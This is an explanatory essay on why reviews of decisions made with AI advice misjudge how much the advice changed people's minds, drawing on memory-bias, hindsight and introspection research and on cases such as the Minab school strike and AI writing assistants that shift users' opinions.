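# Why after-the-fact review of AI-influenced decisions misjudges how minds were changed

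## What a review of an AI-influenced decision has to establish

An after-the-fact review of an AI-influenced decision examines a choice that someone made with advice from an AI system. Usually the choice has turned out badly or somebody disputes it. The decider is the person who made the choice. The reviewer is whoever later judges the decision or the AI's part in it, such as a hospital investigator, a prosecutor, an auditor or a juror. The reviewer has to work out what the advice changed.

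Reviewers almost never see a decider's mind change as it happens, so they infer the change afterwards from the decider's testimony, the final decision, its result and whatever the AI system logged. There is good reason to doubt these inferences. Over half a century of research, psychologists have found that people misremember their earlier beliefs and misjudge decisions whose results they already know.

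### Who carries out reviews, and what they have to go on

Hospitals reviewed missed diagnoses long before AI, and national investigators now examine the AI tools themselves. In August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation into ambient voice technology, a class of tools that listen to clinical conversations and generate the documentation (HSSIB, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*). According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), HSSIB saw signs that the existing channels for noticing and reporting incidents that involve AI are "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that new risks are being detected. Some cases probably never reach a reviewer, and when one does, the AI may have written part of the record that the reviewer reads.

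On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people did when they used AI, including their instructions, warnings and decisions, and of what the system did.

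Civil courts hear malpractice suits, military investigators examine strikes, and company auditors check whether staff followed the firm's rules on using AI. AI developers are also reviewers when they study how their products affect users' judgment. They tend to have better logs than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in what they find.

Reviewers of AI-influenced decisions all work with much the same material. They can interview the person who made the decision. After an American missile strike on an Iranian school, for example, investigators interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Reviewers also know how things turned out, and they have the decision itself, in a patient's notes, a military order or a contract. They may also have a log of what the AI system received and produced, though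 logs vary widely in how much they hold.

Bad results also determine which cases get reviewed. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, point out that a missed cancer routinely leads to a review of the patient's care, while nobody has much reason to investigate a correct diagnosis. For illustration, they assume an 80% chance that a review will document a cancer missed because of AI and a 1% chance that it will document one caught because of AI. The figures are not measurements, but missed cancers do seem more likely to be documented. Parole is a starker case, because when a board follows an algorithm's advice and keeps a prisoner inside, nobody learns whether release would have been safe. A reviewer who works from such case files will see the AI's failures far more often than its successes.

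### Three questions that reviews run together

A review has to establish whether the decider's view changed after the AI's advice, whether the AI caused the change, and whether the decision was good given what the decider knew at the time. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A doctor may change her mind because of an AI and be right to do so, or change it for her own reasons and be wrong. An AI can also have a decisive effect on someone whose view never changed, for example by keeping them from changing it.

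Lehner and Yeo imagine how a hospital could lose these distinctions. A clinician using AI misses a cancer, and the patient is harmed. Reviewers conclude that she would not have missed it without the AI. Because clinicians have an ethical duty to make the final judgment themselves, the hospital reprimands her for deferring to the machine, and a malpractice suit follows. The reviewers have treated the bad result as evidence that the AI influenced her, and the supposed influence as evidence that she decided badly, though nobody has established what she thought before she saw the AI's reading.

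Public disputes can have the same gap. In October 2026 two members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) gives the background. In December 2025 President Trump reportedly asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans might react if US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall, and US forces seized him weeks later. No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. A complete record of the exchange probably wouldn't settle whether it did, because the record would show the question and the answer but not what Trump already intended.

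The school strike is a harder case, because investigators did look into the AI's part and people still disagree about it. On February 28, 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts, who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. In September, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese article relaying American press reports, reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, together with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent target information. Palantir's spokesperson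 replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Some people may have left a wrong entry on the target list while others skipped a check because they trusted software to make it. Whether the AI changed the outcome depends on what the staff would have done without Maven, which is far from clear. An American analyst had noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so a more careful check might have missed it too. Reviewers can learn from interviews what people expected of the software, but not whether a check that nobody made would have caught the error.

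The 2019 entry also makes it harder to judge whether the decision was good given what was known. The organisation had information that the people who approved the strike may never have seen, so a reviewer has to say whose knowledge counts.

Separating the quality of a decision from its result is familiar in law. Department of Justice guidance does this for compliance programs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage under which prosecutors may credit a risk-based program "even if it fails to prevent misconduct".

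### Movement, influence and weight of advice

Movement is the difference between what the decider thought before the AI's advice and what they thought after it. Influence is the difference between what the decider thought or did with the AI and what they would have thought or done without it. Unlike movement, influence is a comparison with something that did not happen. Lehner and Yeo define causation by the same comparison, so the AI caused a decision if the decision would have been different without the AI.

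Take a doctor who looks at a head scan and puts the chance of a brain bleed at 30%. This is her initial judgment, the answer and confidence she holds before seeing any advice. An AI system's estimate is 80%. She looks again and settles on 60%, so the movement is 30 points. Researchers commonly divide such a shift by the distance between the initial judgment and the advice, and they call the ratio the weight of advice:

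weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For the doctor, this gives (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 30/50 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the decider ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. The measure comes from the psychology of advice-taking and needs no change for AI. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used it to compare advice from AI with advice from people.

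Now suppose a second look at the scan, without the AI, would have taken her to 40%. Ten of the 30 points would have come anyway, so the AI's influence is only 20. The weight of 0.6 doesn't account for this because the formula has no term for what she would have thought on her own.

| Quantity | Value | Where a reviewer can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgment | 30% | The doctor's memory, unless she wrote it down |
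| The AI's advice | 80% | The system log |
| Final judgment | 60% | The patient's notes, if she recorded a figure |
| Judgment after a second look without the AI | 40% | Nowhere, since it never happened |

A reviewer needs the 30% to calculate movement and the 40% to calculate influence, but these are the two figures least likely to be on file. For a single case, the 40% is always an estimate. Researchers estimate it by comparing many decisions made with and without AI.

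The change in a person's view can overstate or understate the AI's influence. If a second look alone would have taken the doctor to 60%, the AI had no influence, even though she moved 30 points. If a second look would have lowered her to 20%, the AI's influence was 40 points, more than she moved. Now suppose the AI's estimate had been 30%, the same as hers, and she had therefore skipped a second look that would have taken her to 40%. Her view would not have changed, yet the AI would have kept it 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The Pentagon investigators' reported finding resembles this last case. The allegation is that officers already thought the school was a military site and didn't examine that belief because they trusted Maven. Nobody alleges that the software talked them into it.

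An AI can also change a belief without changing the decision based on it. Suppose the doctor transfers patients to a neurosurgical unit whenever she puts the chance of a bleed above 50%. Without the AI she would have put it at 40% and kept this patient, so the AI changed her decision. If her threshold were 35%, she would have transferred the patient either way, and the AI would have changed only her confidence. A reviewer who compared her views before and after the advice would wrongly conclude that the AI caused the transfer in this second case, because her estimate rose from 30% to 60% and crossed the threshold.

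The weight of advice also has arithmetical weaknesses. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it can be negative or exceed 1, and that it can be unstable when the advice is close to the initial forecast. If the AI's estimate had been 32% and the doctor had moved from 30% to 36%, the weight would be 6/2 = 3, a very large value for a shift of six points. When the advice equals the initial judgment, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

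The same problem arises when the choice is between categories, such as one diagnosis or another. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that one cannot infer reliance when a person's initial decision and the AI's advice agree, because the person may have relied on the AI or may have kept to their own judgment. A competent doctor and an accurate AI probably agree in most cases.

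### Where biases enter

Belief memory bias is the tendency to recall an earlier belief as closer to the present one than it was. It affects a review when the decider reports her initial judgment. Suppose the doctor, who now thinks 60%, tells a reviewer in good faith that she started at about 45%, when she started at 30%. Her apparent movement shrinks from 30 points to 15, and the weight of advice falls from 0.6 to 15/35, or about 0.43. The AI therefore appears to have influenced her less than it did. This can happen before the outcome is known, even in an interview on the afternoon of the decision.

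Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a result was once one knows it. It can also distort the doctor's memory, in a direction that depends on what happened to the patient. If there was a bleed, the doctor may again recall starting at 45%. If there was none, she may recall starting at 10%, which would make the apparent movement 50 points and the weight 50/70, or about 0.71. Her testimony would understate the AI's influence when its advice pointed the right way and overstate it when the advice pointed the wrong way.

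Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, especially when they estimate what the decider would have concluded without the AI. Lehner and Yeo expect that experts reviewing an AI error will often be wrongly confident that "they would not have made that mistake". They cite a malpractice suit, which did not involve AI, over a cancer that a radiologist missed. The defense argued that only someone who already knew where the cancer was could have seen it, and that radiologists who claimed they would have seen it were showing hindsight bias. The court awarded the plaintiff more than $800,000.

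Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse according to how it turned out. It can distort the reviewer's judgment of whether the doctor decided well. Suppose she puts the chance of a bleed at 60% and transfers the patient, who turns out not to have one. If 60% was a sound estimate, about four in ten such patients will have no bleed, and transferring them is as good a decision as transferring the other six. The reviewer should ask whether 60% was reasonable given the scan and what the doctor knew of the AI's record. If the AI had usually been right when it disagreed with her, she had good reason to move towards its estimate, even in a case where it was wrong.

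## Remembering what one believed before

The doctor's weight of advice depends on her initial estimate of 30%. If she never wrote it down, a reviewer can only ask her what it was, and she will probably answer readily and in good faith. Psychologists have tested such recollections by comparing them with what the same people recorded weeks earlier. These comparisons are the main evidence for belief memory bias.

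### How people work out what they used to think

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people largely reconstruct their earlier attitudes instead of retrieving them. Wolfe and Williams (2018) summarize his theory in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. A person starts from their present attitude, then applies an implicit theory, an assumption they may never have put into words, about whether attitudes of this kind stay the same or change. Someone who assumes stability concludes that they must have thought much the same before.

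The assumption is usually right, because most views don't change from one month to the next. It is wrong when a view has just changed, which is the case a reviewer cares about. A person who didn't notice the change has no reason to drop the assumption.

Ross's theory also allows for the opposite error. In 1984, Michael Conway and Ross found that students who had taken a study-skills course recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list did not. Those who took the course expected it to have helped and adjusted their memories to fit. A doctor who has been taught how much an AI system improves diagnosis might likewise remember her earlier view as further from her present one than it was. A reviewer can't tell from her answer whether she assumed her view had changed or stayed the same.

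### Experiments with a record of the earlier belief

Most experiments on this question share a design. Researchers first record a belief, often in a general survey so that it doesn't stand out. Later, participants read a one-sided text, write an essay or join a discussion that pushes against the belief. They then report what they believe now and try to reproduce their original answer. Researchers compare both responses with the original to measure how far each person's belief moved and how inaccurate their recollection is.

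In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell ran an early study of how people remember their past views. Students gave their views on how much control students should have over the courses a university offers, and later wrote essays arguing against their own position. Their attitudes shifted towards the position they had argued for. The views they recalled holding before the essay matched their new attitudes, so they were unaware that they had changed their minds.

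A 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Wolfe and Williams describe, is closer to receiving advice than writing an essay is, because someone else supplied the arguments. High school students discussed busing for racial integration in small groups that shared one opinion, except that the researchers had secretly planted one person in each group to argue strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position, and what they remembered having believed was closer to their new attitudes than to their original ones.

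Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same happens with factual beliefs, using the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. In a survey at the start of the semester, psychology students rated the claim from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe), and the researchers invited only those with fairly firm views (1–3 or 7–9). Some weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words on the research. Half got a text that supported their view, and half got one that opposed it. The students then rated the claim again and handed in the sheet. On a second sheet, the researchers asked them to circle the number they had given at the start of the semester.

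The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117. In the table, the researchers reversed the ratings of students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means the student firmly held their original view, and 5 means they were unsure. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Group | Initial belief | Belief after reading | Recalled initial belief | Actual movement | Movement going by recall |
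|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read a text opposing their view moved most of the way to being unsure. Their recollections of what they had believed before implied a shift about a quarter as large as the real one.

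The raw figures probably overstate the bias a little. The researchers picked students with firm views, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time because some of the first answers were extreme by chance. This would explain why even students who read an agreeing text drifted towards the middle and misremembered their initial belief by 0.42 points. Subtracting the agreeing group's figures from the opposing group's roughly removes this drift, leaving a recall error of about 0.9 points, or about two-thirds of the remaining change in belief of about 1.4 points.

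Students who were better at recognizing sentences from the text, or who could list more of its evidence, were no better at recalling what they had believed before reading it. The size of their error depended mainly on how much their beliefs had changed.

Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because most students had no children and would not hold their views firmly. They suggest that some students may have formed a belief only when the survey asked for one, so they would have little to remember. An expert's settled convictions may be easier to recall, but a doctor also forms her first impression of a particular scan on the spot, and it may last only until she reads the AI's estimate.

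### Why a different order of questions doesn't help

Perhaps the students remembered their old beliefs accurately but didn't want to look inconsistent. They had just written down a new rating, and a very different recollection would have exposed the change. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014) tested this explanation in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, a student research project on which Wolfe and Williams also worked. All the participants read a text that opposed their view on whether television violence causes real violence.

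One group stated their current belief and then recalled their old one, as in the earlier experiments. Their beliefs had moved by 2.51 points on the nine-point scale, and their recollections were off by 1.47. A second group recalled their old belief before rating their current one. Their recollections were off by 1.98 points, slightly more than the first group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people were adjusting their recollections to match an answer they had just given, recalling first should have made them more accurate.

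In both groups, people's current beliefs predicted well what they would recall, and their true initial beliefs added no significant information. This result is weaker evidence of poor memory than it seems, because everyone had started within three points of one end of the scale, so the initial beliefs varied too little to predict much.

In a third group, an experimenter sat with each participant and read out their original rating before asking what they believed now. These participants reported moving only 1.72 points, significantly less than the other two groups. Hessler and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to appear consistent, perhaps more so because the experimenter was present. They also allow that participants may have treated the old rating as one more piece of information and found it hard to ignore. Either way, a reviewer who has a record of the decider's initial judgment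 should ask for her current view before showing it to her. Otherwise, seeing the record may shift her current view towards the old one and make the change look smaller.

### Forecasts recalled after the result is known

The doctor usually knows whether the patient had a bleed by the time a reviewer interviews her. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied how knowing an outcome affects people's memory of their forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, without telling them their memory would be tested. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their original percentages or, if they couldn't, to give the ones they would have given at the time. The students then said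 which events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as biased if more of their errors ran in the predicted direction than against it, which would happen about half the time by chance. For events the students believed had happened, 67% of students were biased after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. This increase falls just short of statistical significance. For events the students believed had not happened, only about 57% were biased, which could well be chance.

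The researchers also fitted lines to the typical recollection at each level of original forecast, in percent:

recalled forecast, event happened = 54 + 0.37 × original forecast

recalled forecast, event did not happen = 7 + 0.63 × original forecast

Students who had given an event a 30% chance would thus remember giving it about 65% if they thought it had happened and about 26% if they thought it hadn't. If doctors remembered like these students, hindsight would badly distort their recollections of cases where there was a bleed and barely affect the others. The lines describe students' political forecasts, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a hospital, and the asymmetry may not apply there either. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people hardly notice when something fails to happen on a state visit. A doctor who orders a follow-up scan, however, would notice that it showed no bleed.

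The students who had written down percentages and were trying to reproduce them leaned towards the known results about as often as a second group, who had made no forecast and could only say what they would have predicted. Asking a doctor to settle on a figure in her head before she opens the AI's reading may therefore do little to help her remember that figure accurately later.

There is less evidence on professionals. A chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) applies the Nixon study to intelligence analysts. Its author found several analysts who had put numbers on their forecasts and asked them to recall those numbers. He says the conditions were far from ideal and the results were not clear-cut, though they tended to agree with the student experiments. He had trouble finding more cases because CIA estimates rarely contained numerical probabilities. Many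 medical records also lack them, so a note may read "bleed unlikely" and contain no figure to check a memory against.

### Recall errors as a by-product of learning

A doctor may misremember what she believed before without being careless or trying to protect her reputation. In *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, Gross, Kreis and colleagues consider the possibility that when people learn something, they revise the knowledge they used to make their original estimate. On this account, if they can't retrieve that estimate later, they work it out again using only the revised knowledge.

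*On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the populations of various countries. One group then saw the true populations of those countries, and a second saw the true populations of other countries. A third saw the same numbers as the first, but labelled as something irrelevant, such as film budgets. All participants then tried to recall their original estimates and estimated the populations of some new countries.

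The film budgets did not distort recall, as they should have done if people's memories simply drifted towards the last number they had seen. The populations of other countries did distort it, even though that group never learned the right answer to any question in the recall test. They had learned roughly how large countries are, and their estimates for new countries improved. Kreis and her co-authors repeated the experiment with 300 people and a more familiar subject, the sugar content of foods, and got the same pattern.

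Learning probably explains only part of the shift in recollections. In both experiments, recollections moved less than estimates for new items did. If participants had simply been estimating again, their recollections should have moved at least as much. Kreis suggests that participants may also have considered how accurate they had probably been the first time.

An AI system could produce this kind of error without giving an opinion on the case under review. For example, it might only show the doctor how often scans like her patient's turn out to contain a bleed. She may then revise her estimate for this patient and, with it, her memory of her earlier estimate. A reviewer who finds no AI recommendation in the log therefore can't conclude that her memory is unaffected. Participants in these experiments recalled their estimates soon after making them, but they had made a whole series. A radiologist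 who reads many scans may be in much the same position by the end of a shift.

### What recall error does to an audit

None of these experiments involved advice from an AI, so applying them to the doctor is an inference. It seems a reasonable one, because the same error appears whether people changed their minds through an essay, a discussion, a text or a table of facts. But an open disagreement with an AI may be easier to remember than a gradual shift while reading an article. The doctor may also have told a colleague her first impression, or ordered a test because of it, which could help her recall what she first thought.

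Suppose she nevertheless makes an error as large as the students' and recalls having started at 50% instead of 30%. Her memory leaves out 20 of the 30 points she moved, or two-thirds, about the share that remained in the spanking experiments after the adjustment for drift. The reviewer calculates a weight of (60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 10/30, or 0.33, instead of 0.6, and concludes that she gave the AI's estimate half as much weight as her own.

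The general effect follows from the definition. Write w for the true weight and r for the share of the movement that the person misplaces. Then

apparent weight = (1 − r) × w / (1 − r × w)

The table applies this to four doctors who all start at 30%, see an estimate of 80%, and misplace two-thirds of their movement.

| Final judgment | Actual movement | Recalled initial judgment | Apparent movement | True weight | Apparent weight |
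|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15 points | 40% | 5 points | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 30 points | 50% | 10 points | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 45 points | 60% | 15 points | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 50 points | 63% | 17 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured in points, the AI's apparent effect shrinks most for the doctors it moved furthest. The apparent weight given to its advice, however, falls most for doctors whose true weight is around 0.6. It doesn't fall at all for a doctor who adopted the AI's figure outright, because her apparent movement and her apparent distance from the advice shrink by the same amount. An audit that relies on recollection would therefore still catch complete deference, but it would miss much of the partial deference, where a doctor moves most of the way to the AI's figure and remembers having started close to where she ended up. For example, a hospital that looked into every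 case with an apparent weight above 0.5 would miss a doctor whose true weight was 0.6.

Interviewing more doctors doesn't solve the problem, since errors that mostly run in one direction don't cancel out. A reviewer also can't safely correct for the average bias. Suppose a doctor remembers starting at 50%. If the reviewer assumes she forgot two-thirds of the change in her estimate, he will conclude that she started at 30%. But if she forgot half, she started at 40%, and if she forgot three-quarters, she started at 20%. If she remembers correctly, as some people do, she started at 50%, and the correction adds 20 points of change that never happened.

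Knowing the result can distort the figures further. If we apply the lines from the Nixon study, purely as an illustration, a doctor whose patient did have a bleed would recall starting at 65%. Her weight would be (60 − 65) / (80 − 65), or −0.33, as if she had moved away from the AI's advice. If there was no bleed, she would recall starting at 26%, and her weight would be (60 − 26) / (80 − 26), or 0.63, which is close to her true weight.

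The doctor also draws lessons from the same misremembered probabilities. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person who gave an event a 30% chance, remembers having given it 50%, and concludes that they more or less knew it would happen. A doctor who reasons this way would undervalue what the AI had told her and might see little reason to consult it next time.

### When the later rating is the better one

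Research on "response shift", which George Howard and his colleagues began in the late 1970s, comes close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that people's later ratings of how they used to be can be more accurate than the ratings they gave at the time. Howard's team evaluated a workshop meant to make people less dogmatic, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, they explained that they hadn't realized at the outset how dogmatic they were. The workshop had changed what they understood by the word, so their two ratings were on different scales. In related work on training in interviewing skills, trainees rated their former selves after the course. The improvement calculated from those ratings agreed better with independent judges' assessments than the improvement calculated from ratings made before and after the course.

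This is a good objection when the scale is vague and the experience teaches people what its points mean, but it is much weaker for the doctor's 30%. A 30% probability means three patients in ten both before and after she sees the AI's estimate. The reviewer wants to know what she thought beforehand, even if she now considers it foolish.

Remembered ratings of one's own competence are more prone to distortion. Suppose the doctor had instead rated her understanding of the scan as 6 out of 7, and the AI then pointed out a type of bleed she had never learned to look for. Asked again about her earlier understanding, she says it was really a 3. The new rating may be more accurate, or it may exaggerate how little she knew, as Conway and Ross found, because people who have just been taught something expect to have been worse before. Howard's team could tell the two apart because they had independent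 judges, and a hospital could do something similar by testing her on comparable scans without the AI.

Even if the 3 correctly rates how well she understood the scan, a reviewer who wants to know what the AI changed needs the 6, because that is the rating she would have acted on. Without the AI, she would have gone on believing that she understood the scan well, and she would probably have sent the patient home as a result.

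## Reporting how much the AI contributed

A reviewer might ask the doctor how much the AI affected her decision instead of asking for her original estimate. This question is harder to answer because she would have to know what caused her judgment, not just recall a number. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can observe such causes in themselves.

### Explanations and thoughts spoken aloud

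In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own choices and judgments. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have played a part, nearly all denied it.

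Nisbett and Wilson argued that people seldom observe what causes their judgments and instead infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people do things. If so, someone who wasn't there should be able to give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application, varying details such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during an interview. Students rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other students, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. The two groups gave very similar answers, but neither group's answers matched the actual effects, except on the applicant's intelligence.

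If the doctor says the AI made her look again at one side of the scan, her explanation is plausible and may be true. But the reviewer could probably have guessed it without her, so her testimony adds less than it seems to. The fluency of her explanation doesn't show that it is true either, since people in choice blindness experiments readily give reasons for choices they never made.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such tests are unfair, because each student saw only one version of the application and couldn't compare their rating with the one they would have given another version. This is a good defense of people's self-knowledge in general, but it doesn't help a reviewer, because the doctor also sees only one version of events, the one with the AI in it.

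Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more useful reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report what they are paying attention to because it is still in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem therefore gives fairly reliable evidence of the steps they took. Thinking aloud usually slows people down without changing how they solve the problem. Someone who explains the solution later has to retrieve those steps and tends to fill the gaps by inference, especially when asked why they did something. Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson described came from asking people about causes they had never attended to, often well after the event.

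On this view, a recording of the doctor muttering "bright patch on the left, could be an artifact" is better evidence than her account in an interview a month later. But the recording only covers what crossed her mind. Shoppers who had thought aloud about the stockings would probably have talked about the fabric and still not have mentioned position. If an AI's estimate of 80% raises the doctor's own estimate without her dwelling on it, she may have nothing to say about it at the time or afterwards.

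### Denying that an AI had any effect

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked people whether ChatGPT's advice had changed their moral judgment. They ran the study in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Participants first read an answer from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. They then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, they could divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge. The advice swayed participants' judgments in both versions, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

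Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This doesn't prove much by itself, because many may have agreed with the advice all along. Better evidence comes from the judgments they said they would have made without it. Participants were randomly assigned the advice they read, so the two groups should have judged about alike without it. Yet their imagined judgments differed in the direction of the advice they had read. Some participants must therefore have mistaken ChatGPT's conclusion for one they would have reached anyway.

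The researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. Because they dropped the others after assigning the advice, the groups they compared may have differed slightly. People who paid attention to the advice may also be easier to sway than people who skimmed it.

Participants were less confident about others than about themselves. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. A hospital might therefore get more candid answers by asking its doctors how much AI sways their colleagues, but a reviewer would learn nothing from them about a particular decision.

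These participants knew they had received advice, but people who use autocomplete may not think of its suggestions as advice. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

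Jakesch and his colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand, then asked 1,097 participants to write about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking.

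People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, people who wrote unaided didn't change their opinions, so the passage of a few weeks can't explain the difference. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. If the doctor says she typed every word of her note, she may be right, but reading the suggestions she rejected could still have shifted her view.

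Roughly three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. Some of these denials could be true. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved half a point, or that a quarter moved two points and the rest didn't move, in which case three-quarters would be right to say that the assistant hadn't changed their minds. The experiments show that many people deny an influence that is real for the group, but a reviewer can't tell whether any one person's denial is true.

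Some participants in the second experiment read a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others learned of it straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, as saying that "nothing helped". A hospital therefore can't assume that warning its staff about an AI system put them on their guard. And if a reviewer tells the doctor that the AI was faulty, her opinion won't necessarily return to what it was before she used the AI.

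Warnings do work in some settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two of the three experiments, warned participants made fewer errors and followed the AI's mistaken recommendations less often. In the third, the warning didn't stop them from following bad suggestions, but they repeated the AI's mistakes less when they later worked alone. Warned participants knew to look for wrong classifications, whereas an argument about the death penalty can be one-sided without containing an error to catch. Reading a scan seems closer to the classification task, so a warning might help the doctor more than it helped the essay writers.

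### When people notice the influence

Not everyone denies that AI influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the sources people credited with the sources that had changed their ratings. They showed 278 people four Amazon products and asked how they felt about each and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Participants answered after reading the product description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and once more after reading the other. The researchers measured each source's effect as the change in rating right after it appeared. Participants later ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

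In about 67% of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever source had moved them more. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had moved them more, and in about 5% they made the opposite error. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They conclude that people underestimate the effect of AI summaries.

About a third of the answers that favored the AI summary didn't match the ratings, and the same was true of the answers that favored the reviews. Going by this study, a reviewer has as much reason to doubt a person who credits the AI as one who credits something else. More of the errors understated the AI's influence because participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, so they had few chances to give it too much credit.

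A helpfulness ranking also only roughly measures influence. Suppose someone rates a camera 3 out of 5, raises her rating to 4 after reading a favorable AI summary, then reads favorable reviews and stays at 4. By the researchers' measure, the summary caused the whole change. But if the reviews alone would also have raised her rating to 4, she isn't wrong to call them more helpful. This is the same difference between movement and influence, and it probably accounts for some of the 28%.

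People can also notice when an AI has influenced them more. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances. This group reported feeling more influenced, and 59.2% of them reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Participants had committed to a ranking shortly before and then argued about it with the AI, so a change would have been hard to miss.

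The same participants didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent than the others did. A reviewer who asks the doctor how far she trusted the AI therefore won't learn how much it influenced her. She may have had a low opinion of the system and still have moved a long way towards its estimate.

### Remembering whose idea it was

Reviewers often ask a more factual-sounding question, such as whether a diagnosis or a sentence in a report came from the AI or from the person who signed it. The answer depends on source memory, the memory of where an idea or text came from. People can remember an idea well and still be wrong about where it came from.

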